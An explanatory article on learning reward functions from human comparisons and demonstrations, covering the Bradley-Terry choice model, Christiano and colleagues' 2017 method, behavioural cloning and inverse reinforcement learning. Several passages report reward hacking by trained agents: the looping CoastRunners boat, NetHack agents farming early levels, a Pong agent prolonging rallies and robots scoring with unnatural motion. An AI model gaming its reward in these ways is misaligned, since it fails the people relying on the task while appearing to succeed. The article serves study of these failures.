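# Learning reward functions from human comparisons and demonstrations, and what the methods assume about human judgement

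## Background: rewards, dynamics and human feedback

Reward learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training a program when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People watch clips of the program's behaviour and say which is better, or they perform the task themselves, and an algorithm infers what the program should aim for. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Normally an engineer writes the rule that assigns the reward. A rule inferred from people's judgements can inherit their mistakes, including mistakes about how the agent's surroundings work.

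### A grid world

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with a grid of a few squares, in which an agent has to walk from the start to the goal without falling into a hole.

| top left | top middle | top right |
|---|---|---|
| start | ledge | goal |
| wall | hole | wall |

The agent's situation at a given moment is its *state*, here the square it stands on. In each state it picks an *action* (up, down, left or right). The *dynamics*, also called the transition function, give the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s. On dry ground every move succeeds, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, r(s, a). The reward is −1 for an ordinary move, 10 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling into the hole, as in the larger grids of *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, by Shaheen,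 West and Zhang (2026). The attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into the hole. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formal version of this model, the Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

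The agent tries to maximise its expected *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and in this example it is 0.9. The short way, along the ledge, then has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The long way, through the top row, takes four moves and has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58.

Three further quantities recur in the work on human feedback. The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from there on if the agent acts as well as possible. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a first and acting as well as possible afterwards. The *advantage* A(s, a), which Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use to analyse how people choose between clips, is the difference between the two:

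Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = max Q(s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The sum runs over all possible next states and the maximum over all actions. On dry ground the start has a value of 8, the return from taking the short way. Going up from the start leads to the top left square, whose value is 6.2, so Q(start, up) = −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58. The advantage of going up is 4.58 − 8 = −3.42, so the detour lowers the return by 3.42. Going right has an advantage of zero, as the best action always does. Replacing "as well as possible" with "as that policy would" in the definitions gives all three quantities for any other policy.

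Now suppose the ledge is icy, as in the slippery version of Shaheen and colleagues' grids, where an agent next to a hole slides into it with probability 1/3. The value of the ledge drops from 10 to ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 100, or about −26.7, and going right from the start is now worth −1 + 0.9 × (−26.7), or about −25. The route along the top row avoids the ledge and is still worth 4.58, so the best first move is now up, although the reward function has not changed.

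Outside such toy problems, the agent rarely knows the dynamics at the start and has to learn from experience what its actions lead to. There are also far too many states to list, so *deep* reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent the policy, the values or both.

### Why rewards are hard to write

In the grid, success means reaching a particular square, so anyone can write the reward in one line. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the harder examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from obvious which function would indicate that the table is clean.

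Even when a program can detect success, an agent may succeed too rarely to learn from it. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers usually reward the game's score instead, which rises when an agent kills monsters, collects gold or descends further. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there instead of going deeper.

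This is *reward hacking*: behaviour that scores well on the reward while failing the task the reward stands for. The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players earn points for hitting targets along the course. An agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The agent could exploit this reward, which looks reasonable for following a course, because the game's dynamics make the targets reappear. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without also considering the environment.

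According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), designers usually work by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy, look at what the policy does, and revise the reward. Language models now do some of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems that use them and says that rewards written by language models typically far surpass human-written ones.

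A policy can still score highly and behave badly. In that comparison, a simulated care robot did well on the benchmark's own measure of scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Among 67 policies trained on a benchmark of humanoid robots, nine earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The raters were two of the study's authors, so their judgements are weak evidence of what other people would find unnatural. But the researchers also scripted a policy that hops along facing backwards and another that rocks in place, and these earned about as much reward even though they are plainly not walking or crawling.

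### What a person can supply instead

The methods use occasional human feedback instead of having a person score every step. A person could in principle replace the reward function this way, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it would take too much human time, since deep reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. People also find it hard to give consistent numerical scores.

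One option is a *comparison*, in which a person watches two *clips* (short sequences of states and actions) and says which is better. The person only has to recognise a good attempt, not perform the task, and the researcher can choose which clips to show. But each answer provides very little information. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that, as a result, reward models trained on comparisons can come to rely on incidental features of the clips.

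A *demonstration*, a recording of someone performing the task, gives much more information than a comparison. It also demands much more of the person, and is nearly impossible for most people when the robot has many joints and is not built like a human. An agent that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform its teacher, and people do not always act as they would want a machine to act.

Giving a *correction* is partway between watching the agent and doing the task oneself. The agent proposes or begins something, and the person changes it. In one of the games Shaheen and colleagues designed, players drag points on a planned path to where they think the path should go.

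Lastly, the person can give a *rating* of a single piece of behaviour, as good or bad or on a scale. With nothing to compare against, raters' standards drift. It is also unclear what a rating measures. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts two interpretations. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, predicts the trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction, using approval in place of reward. COACH, from 2017, treats approval as an advantage, citing evidence that people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy. Under this interpretation, a trainer may praise an action early in training but stop once the agent takes it routinely.

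Raters cannot see some of the things that determine whether a robot has succeeded. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters judged whether a robot had completed its task. Their verdicts correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for the care robot. The researchers suspect that the second correlation was lower because the care robot's success depends on quantities such as contact force, which do not show on video.

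There is a common mathematical frame for most of these kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues proposed it in 2020 under the name reward-rational choice, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) is a recent work that uses it. The person picks an option c from a set, each option stands for some behaviour, and better behaviour is exponentially more likely:

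P(c) ∝ exp(β r(c))

Here r(c) is the total reward of behaviour c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option; at β = 0 the choice is random. In a comparison, the options are the two clips. In a demonstration, they are the actions available to the person at each step, and the action value Q(s, a) replaces r(c). Q depends on the dynamics, so the modeller has to choose whose model of the dynamics to use.

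The usual choice is the environment's own dynamics. This choice relies on the *matched-dynamics assumption*, which is that the *believed dynamics* (what the person thinks the dynamics are) match the true ones. For example, if a passenger asks for the long way round because they wrongly think a bridge is closed, a driver who makes this assumption will conclude that the passenger likes long drives. Shaheen and colleagues argue that the main deep reinforcement learning methods all make this assumption, often without their designers recognising it.

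### Learning a reward or learning a policy

An algorithm can use the feedback to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that outputs a reward for each step, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. Fitting a reward model to demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Alternatively, the algorithm can adjust the policy to make the preferred or demonstrated behaviour more likely, without estimating a reward.

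If every demonstration in the grid took place on dry ground and began by moving right, a policy that copies them will still move right when the ledge freezes over, for an expected return of −25. An agent that had recovered the reward could replan under the new dynamics and take the top row. Kaufmann and colleagues mention more practical benefits of a reward model: researchers can test it separately from the policy, and the agent can train on any amount of unlabelled experience. But a reward model is only an estimate, and an agent can hack a learned reward as well as a hand-written one. Learning a policy directly from comparisons was rare for a long time and has come back mainly for language models. Because learning a reward from scratch can take a great deal of data, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's imperfect reward and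 uses comparisons to repair it.

Both approaches are older than their deep-learning versions. Akrour and colleagues and, independently, Cheng and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, at first to learn policies directly. In 2012 and 2014, Akrour's group asked people to rank whole trajectories, or complete runs of behaviour, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. This assumption let the method learn from few answers, but limited it to small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. Ranking whole trajectories was also slow. By using clips of one or two seconds instead, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

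### The test beds

Two sets of tasks recur in this literature. The first is Atari video games, which agents play through a software interface called the Arcade Learning Environment, usually with the game's score as the reward. These games take little compute to simulate and often run faster than real time. The second is simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the agent controls a jointed body and the standard rewards are simple functions of distances, positions and velocities. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* still included MuJoCo tasks among its benchmarks in 2026.

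All these tasks come with a score, which researchers use to evaluate methods meant to work without one. They hide the score from the agent, train it on feedback alone, and then check how high it scores and how close it comes to an agent trained on the score itself. On a task without a score, they can only show people videos of the result and ask what they think.

A known score also makes it possible to use a *simulated judge*, a program that answers comparisons by looking up which clip earned more true reward. Its answers cost almost nothing, so an experimenter can give one agent 350 of them and another 1,400 to measure the effect of the extra labels. Recruiting people is slow and their answers vary, which may be why, as Kaufmann and colleagues suggest, many studies of new methods rely on simulated feedback. But such a judge has no beliefs about the environment, so experiments that use it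 cannot reveal any harm a person's mistaken beliefs would cause.

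## Learning a reward function from comparisons of clips

The standard way to learn a reward from comparisons dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained deep networks on people's choices between clips lasting a second or two. They called their method preference-based reinforcement learning. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers now often cite the 2017 paper as a founding work of that approach too.

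### Three processes at once

The method maintains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes keep them up to date:

1. The agent acts in the environment. The reward model assigns a reward to each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and plays them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
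3. A training routine refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

The processes run in parallel. The agent keeps practising while a person compares clips, which took three to five seconds per pair, and it switches to the new reward model whenever one is ready. Because the reward changes during training, Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly towards actions that earned more reward and had already worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They used A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the simulated robots.

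The researchers collect a quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks, and 500 on each Atari game, while the agent still moves at random, because an agent that trains on an arbitrary reward may settle into a bad policy and never leave it. They then ask for comparisons less and less often. On the robot tasks, the rate has halved after two million steps and fallen to a quarter of its initial value after six million. The later comparisons are still necessary because a better agent reaches situations that did not appear in the early clips.

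### Turning answers into rewards

The reward model outputs a number for each step, but people only choose between whole clips. A *choice model*, which is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one clip to another, connects the two. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards within each clip to get its *partial return*, R, and assume that

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

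This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. It is also the reward-rational choice formula from the previous section, with two options and β = 1. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the partial returns. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

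Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a partial return of 3 and the second a partial return of 1. The probability that a person prefers the first is then e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88.

The researchers made one change to this formula. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which turns 0.88 into 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better, whereas in the plain formula the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows.

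To fit the reward model, the training routine minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities match the answers. For one comparison it is

loss = −μ₁ ln P − μ₂ ln(1 − P)

The weights μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and ½ each for a tie. With partial returns of 3 and 1, the possible answers have these losses:

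| Answer | Loss, plain formula (P = 0.88) | Loss, allowing for random answers (P = 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| first clip is better | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| second clip is better | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| tie | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| can't tell | none (pair discarded) | none (pair discarded) |

Training changes the network's weights to lower the sum of these losses over all the answers. Under the plain formula, the slope of the loss with respect to R₁ is P − μ₁. If the person picks the first clip, as expected, the slope is −0.12 and training raises R₁ slightly. If the person picks the second, the slope is 0.88, about seven times as steep, and training lowers R₁. If the person calls a tie, the slope is 0.38 and training moves the two partial returns closer together.

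Allowing for random answers limits how much a single mistake can add to the loss. If the gap were 10 and the person pressed the wrong button, the loss would be 10 under the plain formula but only about 3 under the amended one.

Because the loss depends only on the sum of a clip's predicted rewards, each comparison adjusts the prediction for every step in the clip equally. The model can't learn from a single comparison which moment made the clip good or bad. It can learn this only from many comparisons, for example if the ball drops past the paddle in most of the clips people reject and few of those they choose.

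People's inconsistency can also carry information. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates this with a choice between a safe action, worth 0, and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. A judge who never errs will prefer the winning clip to the safe one and the safe one to the losing one whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so no number of this judge's answers can show whether to gamble. A judge who errs as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts would choose the safe clip over the winning one about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. The difference between these error rates would show whether to gamble, but detecting it would take an enormous number of comparisons.

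The basic scheme has changed little. *PrefMoE* (2026), a method for learning from unreliable labels, starts from the same formula and loss and also counts a tie as half a vote for each clip.

### A constant that comparisons cannot determine

An Atari clip in these experiments is 25 steps long. If the reward model added a constant c to the reward for every step, both partial returns would rise by 25c:

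exp(R₁ + 25c) / (exp(R₁ + 25c) + exp(R₂ + 25c)) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The factor exp(25c) cancels, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant therefore fit the answers equally well, as long as the clips in each pair are the same length.

This does no harm if every attempt at the task lasts the same number of steps, since the constant then raises the return of every policy equally, but it can do a lot of harm if attempts can end early. If we add 3 to every reward in the dry grid from the previous section, an ordinary move earns 2 and reaching the goal earns 13. The short way to the goal then has a return of 2 + 0.9 × 13 = 13.7, while wandering back and forth forever has a return of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. The best policy is now to stay away from the goal, even though the added constant changes no comparison between clips of equal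 length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that this problem arose "dramatically" in its experiments.

Christiano and colleagues choose the constant by convention, shifting the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero. They also rescale the rewards to a fixed standard deviation, which does not change which policy is best but lets them keep the learning algorithm's usual settings.

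They also removed early endings, which can reveal the goal to the agent. In the standard robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, so an agent that happens to receive positive rewards will learn to stay upright just to keep collecting them, without anyone having told it that falling is bad. The researchers instead let the attempt continue after a fall and added a penalty for falling to the true reward, which the agent had to discover through feedback. In the Atari games, they hid the signals that the agent had lost a life or that the game was over, so play became one continuous stretch.

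The games also display the score, which a network could learn to use as a reward. The researchers covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven games, and hid the count of remaining enemies in BeamRider and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. With these changes, feedback was the agent's only source of information about the goal.

### Choosing which pairs to show

A person can label only a tiny fraction of the agent's behaviour, less than 1 per cent in these experiments, so the labels are best used where they will change the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues train an *ensemble* of three reward models. Each trains on a different random sample of the answers, and the agent receives the average of their normalised outputs.

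The program that chooses questions draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs. Each of the three models predicts which clip the person will prefer, and the program keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is a good candidate, because the person's answer will show that at least one model is badly wrong. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair, because the models already agree and another answer may add little.

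The researchers call choosing pairs by disagreement a crude approximation. Ideally the program would estimate how much each answer is worth to the agent, but that is much harder to compute. In their tests, the rule performed worse than picking pairs at random on some tasks. Later work has been more favourable. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, compared several ways of choosing pairs. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted disagreement because it most reliably produced the best policies in that comparison. Both papers used simulated judges, though. Unless programmed otherwise, these can always tell two close clips apart, which people often cannot do, as the last part of this section describes.

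### Results on robots and Atari games

Most of the human labels came from contractors who did not know the algorithm and had only a short description of each task. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right or, if the two were roughly equal, the one in which it was higher. The contractors were applying a written rule, so these experiments test whether the method can recover a goal from people who have been told what it is. They provide less evidence about how well it works when people have to form their own view of what is good.

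The instructions also encouraged contractors to judge as the choice model assumes. They were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen", counting only what they saw and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation. This is close to asking for the partial return, and people without such instructions may judge differently. Before labelling an Atari game, contractors also had to play it for five minutes to get at least a rough idea of how it works, which short clips often do not show.

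On the eight robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human labels were usually slightly less useful than simulated ones, ranging from half as useful to equally useful depending on the task. With 1,400 simulated labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it is also high for behaviour that usually comes before a success.

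Feedback from people clearly worked better than feedback from the simulated judge on one robot, the four-legged Ant. Contractors had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this instruction guided training better than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With a simulated judge the results varied a good deal:

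| Game | Agent trained on simulated comparisons |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | matched or came close to an agent trained on the score, with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | eventually came close, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders | never caught up, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | never caught up; scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | learned poorly, as did the agent trained on the score |

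On most games, human labels did as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated labels. They were often about as useful as 40 per cent fewer simulated labels. The researchers attributed the shortfall to mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same game, and contractors labelling in bursts, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human labels never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so neither the score nor a judge based on it gives the agent much to learn from, whereas people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

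These comparisons between people and programs rest on little evidence. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, while those with simulated labels are averages of three or five runs. On two of the robot tasks, one of the paper's authors supplied the labels for lack of time. The broad finding that a few hundred comparisons are enough for simple robot tasks is much better supported than the ranking of people against simulated judges on any one task.

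The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also collected in under an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the scenery confused it. The evidence that the agents learned these behaviours is a set of videos. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves, so the judges knew the method and the result they wanted.

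"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that a day of computing for an Atari game cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels took around five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The paper argues that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since they already cost about as much as the computing, but later methods need far fewer labels.

### Which parts of the method matter

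Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones affected performance. They retrained the agents each time with simulated labels, using 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

The most striking failure came from collecting all the labels at the beginning, so that the reward model learned only from the agent's early behaviour. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike any in the training clips, where no labels constrained the model's predictions. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, so it kept up extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots. This is reward hacking of a learned reward that captured only half of the goal. Within this method, the remedy is to keep collecting comparisons, so that people can mark down such rallies when they appear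 in the clips.

On the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed far more comparisons to reach the same performance with single frames than with clips. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. People took a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they took rose in proportion to the clip's duration. The researchers aimed for the shortest length in that range. In the Atari games, longer clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context.

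In another test, a simulated judge reported each clip's exact total reward instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that total. Exact totals contain strictly more information than comparisons, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. This is probably because the size of the rewards varies widely in those tasks, which makes exact totals hard to predict, while a comparison only requires the model to get the order right. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

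### Pairs that people cannot compare

A tie is evidence that two clips are about equally good, whereas a "can't tell" answer removes the pair from the data. The 2017 instructions reserved that answer for clips that people did not understand or found hard to evaluate, such as one in which the pendulum had swung off the edge of the screen.

Discarding these pairs seems to do little harm, at least in simulation. Lee and colleagues trained agents with several simulated judges, each imitating a different human weakness. One discarded pairs in which neither clip showed much of the desired behaviour, another declared a tie when the clips were close, and a third gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Discards and ties did little harm, and on a four-legged walking robot they led to better results than a judge that answered every question correctly. Wrong answers often did serious harm. This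 suggests that people should be free to skip a pair rather than guess. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses a simulated judge that discards pairs by the same rule.

With real people, however, much of the labelling effort can go into comparisons that are then discarded. In an experiment in *DAPPER* (2025), people judged around 60 per cent of the most similar pairs to be indistinguishable. When they did state a preference, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time no matter how similar the clips were, and always right once the clips differed enough.

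Choosing pairs by disagreement can make this worse, since reward models are perhaps most likely to disagree about clips of similar quality. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, compared disagreement with a method that treats skipped pairs as useful data. Their method trains a network to represent each clip as a point, placing the clips of a skipped pair close together and those of a clearly ranked pair far apart. It then favours new pairs at distances where people have usually been able to answer, and picks among these by disagreement. On a simulated walking robot, with 100 answers per run from human labellers, the results were:

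| | Disagreement alone | Mu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| pairs people could answer | 53% | 63% |
| answers that agreed with the true reward | 67% | 87% |
| return of the trained agent | 266 | 421 |

With only three runs of each, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap in returns is large compared with the variation between runs. Asking only about the clearest pairs did not work well, probably because the questions became too similar.

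These approaches all treat a failure to compare as a sign that the clips are too similar or too uninformative. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that declining to compare can also be a considered answer. If a car drives faster in one clip and more safely in the other, a person may understand both clips and still decline to rank them. Discarding the pair then loses evidence that the person cares about both speed and safety and that the two conflict. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people who were allowed to put off a decision chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

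Their model gives each clip a separate value for each objective. For two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the first clip beats the second on each. Every possible answer then gets a score:

first is better: (d₁ + d₂) / 2

second is better: −(d₁ + d₂) / 2

tie: α

incomparable: γ |d₁ − d₂| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The constants α and β set how readily the person calls a pair tied or incomparable, and γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict. With one objective and no ties or incomparable pairs, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

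The paper's example uses α = 1, β = 0 and γ = ½. With these values, the person prefers the first clip with probability 0.94 if it is better by 4 on both speed and safety. If it is better by 4 on speed but worse by 4 on safety, the most likely answer is "incomparable", with probability 0.78, and each clip has a 0.05 chance of being preferred. A Bradley-Terry model that added the two objectives together would give these two clips equal scores and predict an even split, just as it would for two identical clips.

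The extra answer makes the rewards harder to learn. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases can have a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which would guarantee that a fitting procedure finds the best solution. Even with unlimited data, which of two objectives is which, and how strongly they diverge, cannot be determined from the comparisons. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards explain the answers equally well, and only the sum of the objectives is certain, up to the usual constant.

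They illustrate this on a 5 × 5 grid, with 5,000 comparisons from a simulated expert. With two objectives, reaching a target and staying near the top row, the method recovered both rewards well. With a third objective, avoiding squares next to obstacles, it assigned some of the penalty for obstacles to the other two rewards.

No people took part, and the simulated expert followed the same formula that the method was fitting, so the example cannot show whether real refusals to compare fit the model. The model also covers only refusals caused by conflict between objectives. The paper distinguishes these from refusals caused by confusion or missing information, which the "can't tell" button of 2017 was mainly for. If someone pressed that button because the pendulum was off the screen, this model would treat the answer as evidence of conflicting goals. An interface would need separate buttons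 for "I can't see what is happening" and "each is better in its own way" before anyone could apply the model safely.

### From robots to language models

Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it. In the version Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare two written responses to a prompt instead of two clips. The reward model, usually still fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, scores each response as a whole. Training starts from a model that can already write, with a penalty for moving too far from it. In the standard version, the response does not affect which prompt comes next, so there are no dynamics for a judge to misunderstand. By Lambert's account, learning from preferences is now one stage in training a language model, alongside imitation of good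 answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.

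## Learning from demonstrations

An algorithm can learn from demonstrations by copying the recorded actions or by inferring the reward behind them.

### Copying actions

*Behavioural cloning* treats each recorded state as a question and the action the demonstrator took there as the answer. A neural network learns to give the same answers by maximising

Σ log π(a | s)

over all the state-action pairs in the recordings. This is ordinary supervised learning, the technique that teaches a network to label photographs. It needs no reward and no contact with the environment.

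A policy's actions determine which states it meets next, whereas a network that mislabels one photograph does not change the next one. In the dry grid, every demonstration goes right along the ledge. If the copied policy goes up by mistake, it lands on the top left square, where it has no demonstration to copy and is likely to make more mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how severe this *compounding error* can become. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, and an attempt lasts T steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the policy would make about Tε of them. In the worst case the number of mistakes grows as T²ε, because one mistake can lead to mistakes on every later step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, isolated mistakes would average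 0.1 per attempt, while an agent that never recovers from its first mistake would act wrongly on about 5 steps on average. Over 1,000 steps, the averages are 1 and 368.

DAgger collects expert answers for the states the learner reaches. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each state, and the learner retrains on all the answers so far. Its total error then grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. But the expert has to stay available throughout training.

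The quadratic growth is partly a product of how researchers analysed cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic formula above can achieve linear growth if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state and a single network that can represent the demonstrator's policy chooses the action at every step. In their experiments on a walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, they scaled rewards to the length of the attempt, and the shortfall relative to the expert did not increase as attempts got longer. Quadratic growth can still be unavoidable when demonstrators act partly at random.

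Robots can fare much worse than either figure. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a copying error that is small by the usual measure can still grow as 2 to the power of the number of steps. A common defence is *action chunking*, in which the network predicts several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before looking again. With chunks of ten actions, the worst-case growth per step falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.27. A policy that chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an earlier state, gets the same reduction, so the benefit does not come from making fewer decisions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that, in systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance, long enough chunks keep the error bounded however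 long the attempt lasts.

### Inferring the reward behind the actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are the best behaviour, or close to it. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is difficult because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations.

On the dry grid, many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes every route equally good, including the one the demonstrator took. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best route unchanged. Since no demonstrator falls into the hole, the recordings contain no information about how bad falling is. Suppose the algorithm assigns the hole a reward of 0 instead of −100. On dry ground the agent still takes the best route. When the ledge freezes, the ledge is worth ⅔ × 10,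 or 6.7, under this reward, so going right from the start is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6.7 = 5. The top row is worth 4.58, so the agent walks onto the ice, and its expected return under the true reward is −25.

A subtler ambiguity comes from *reward shaping*. Give every state an arbitrary number Φ(s), with zero for the end of the attempt, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − Φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

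Over a whole attempt, the added terms cancel on average except for the one at the start, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. If Φ is the value function V, the new reward is the advantage. In the dry grid, this reward is 0 for each step along the ledge and −3.42 for going up from the start.

The shaping formula depends on the environment's dynamics. An agent that maximises the dry-ground advantages will still move right when the ledge freezes, because those advantages were calculated for a safe ledge. A reward that is correct up to shaping in one environment can therefore be badly wrong in another.

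### Choosing by maximum entropy

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed the most widely used way of choosing among the candidates, which they revised in 2010. Their method matches what the demonstrations show while assuming as little as possible about everything else. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still applies this principle, to systems with very large numbers of interacting agents.

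In the basic version, the reward is a weighted sum of features φ(s, a), such as whether a step is an ordinary move or a fall. The algorithm looks for the policy with the greatest *causal entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are:

maximise E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

subject to E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] under the policy = the same average in the demonstrations

So the policy has to make as many moves and falls as the demonstrator, on average, and is otherwise as random as it can be. The weights of the reward are the Lagrange multipliers of this problem, which measure how strongly the reward must encourage each feature to produce the match. The resulting policy has the form

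π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

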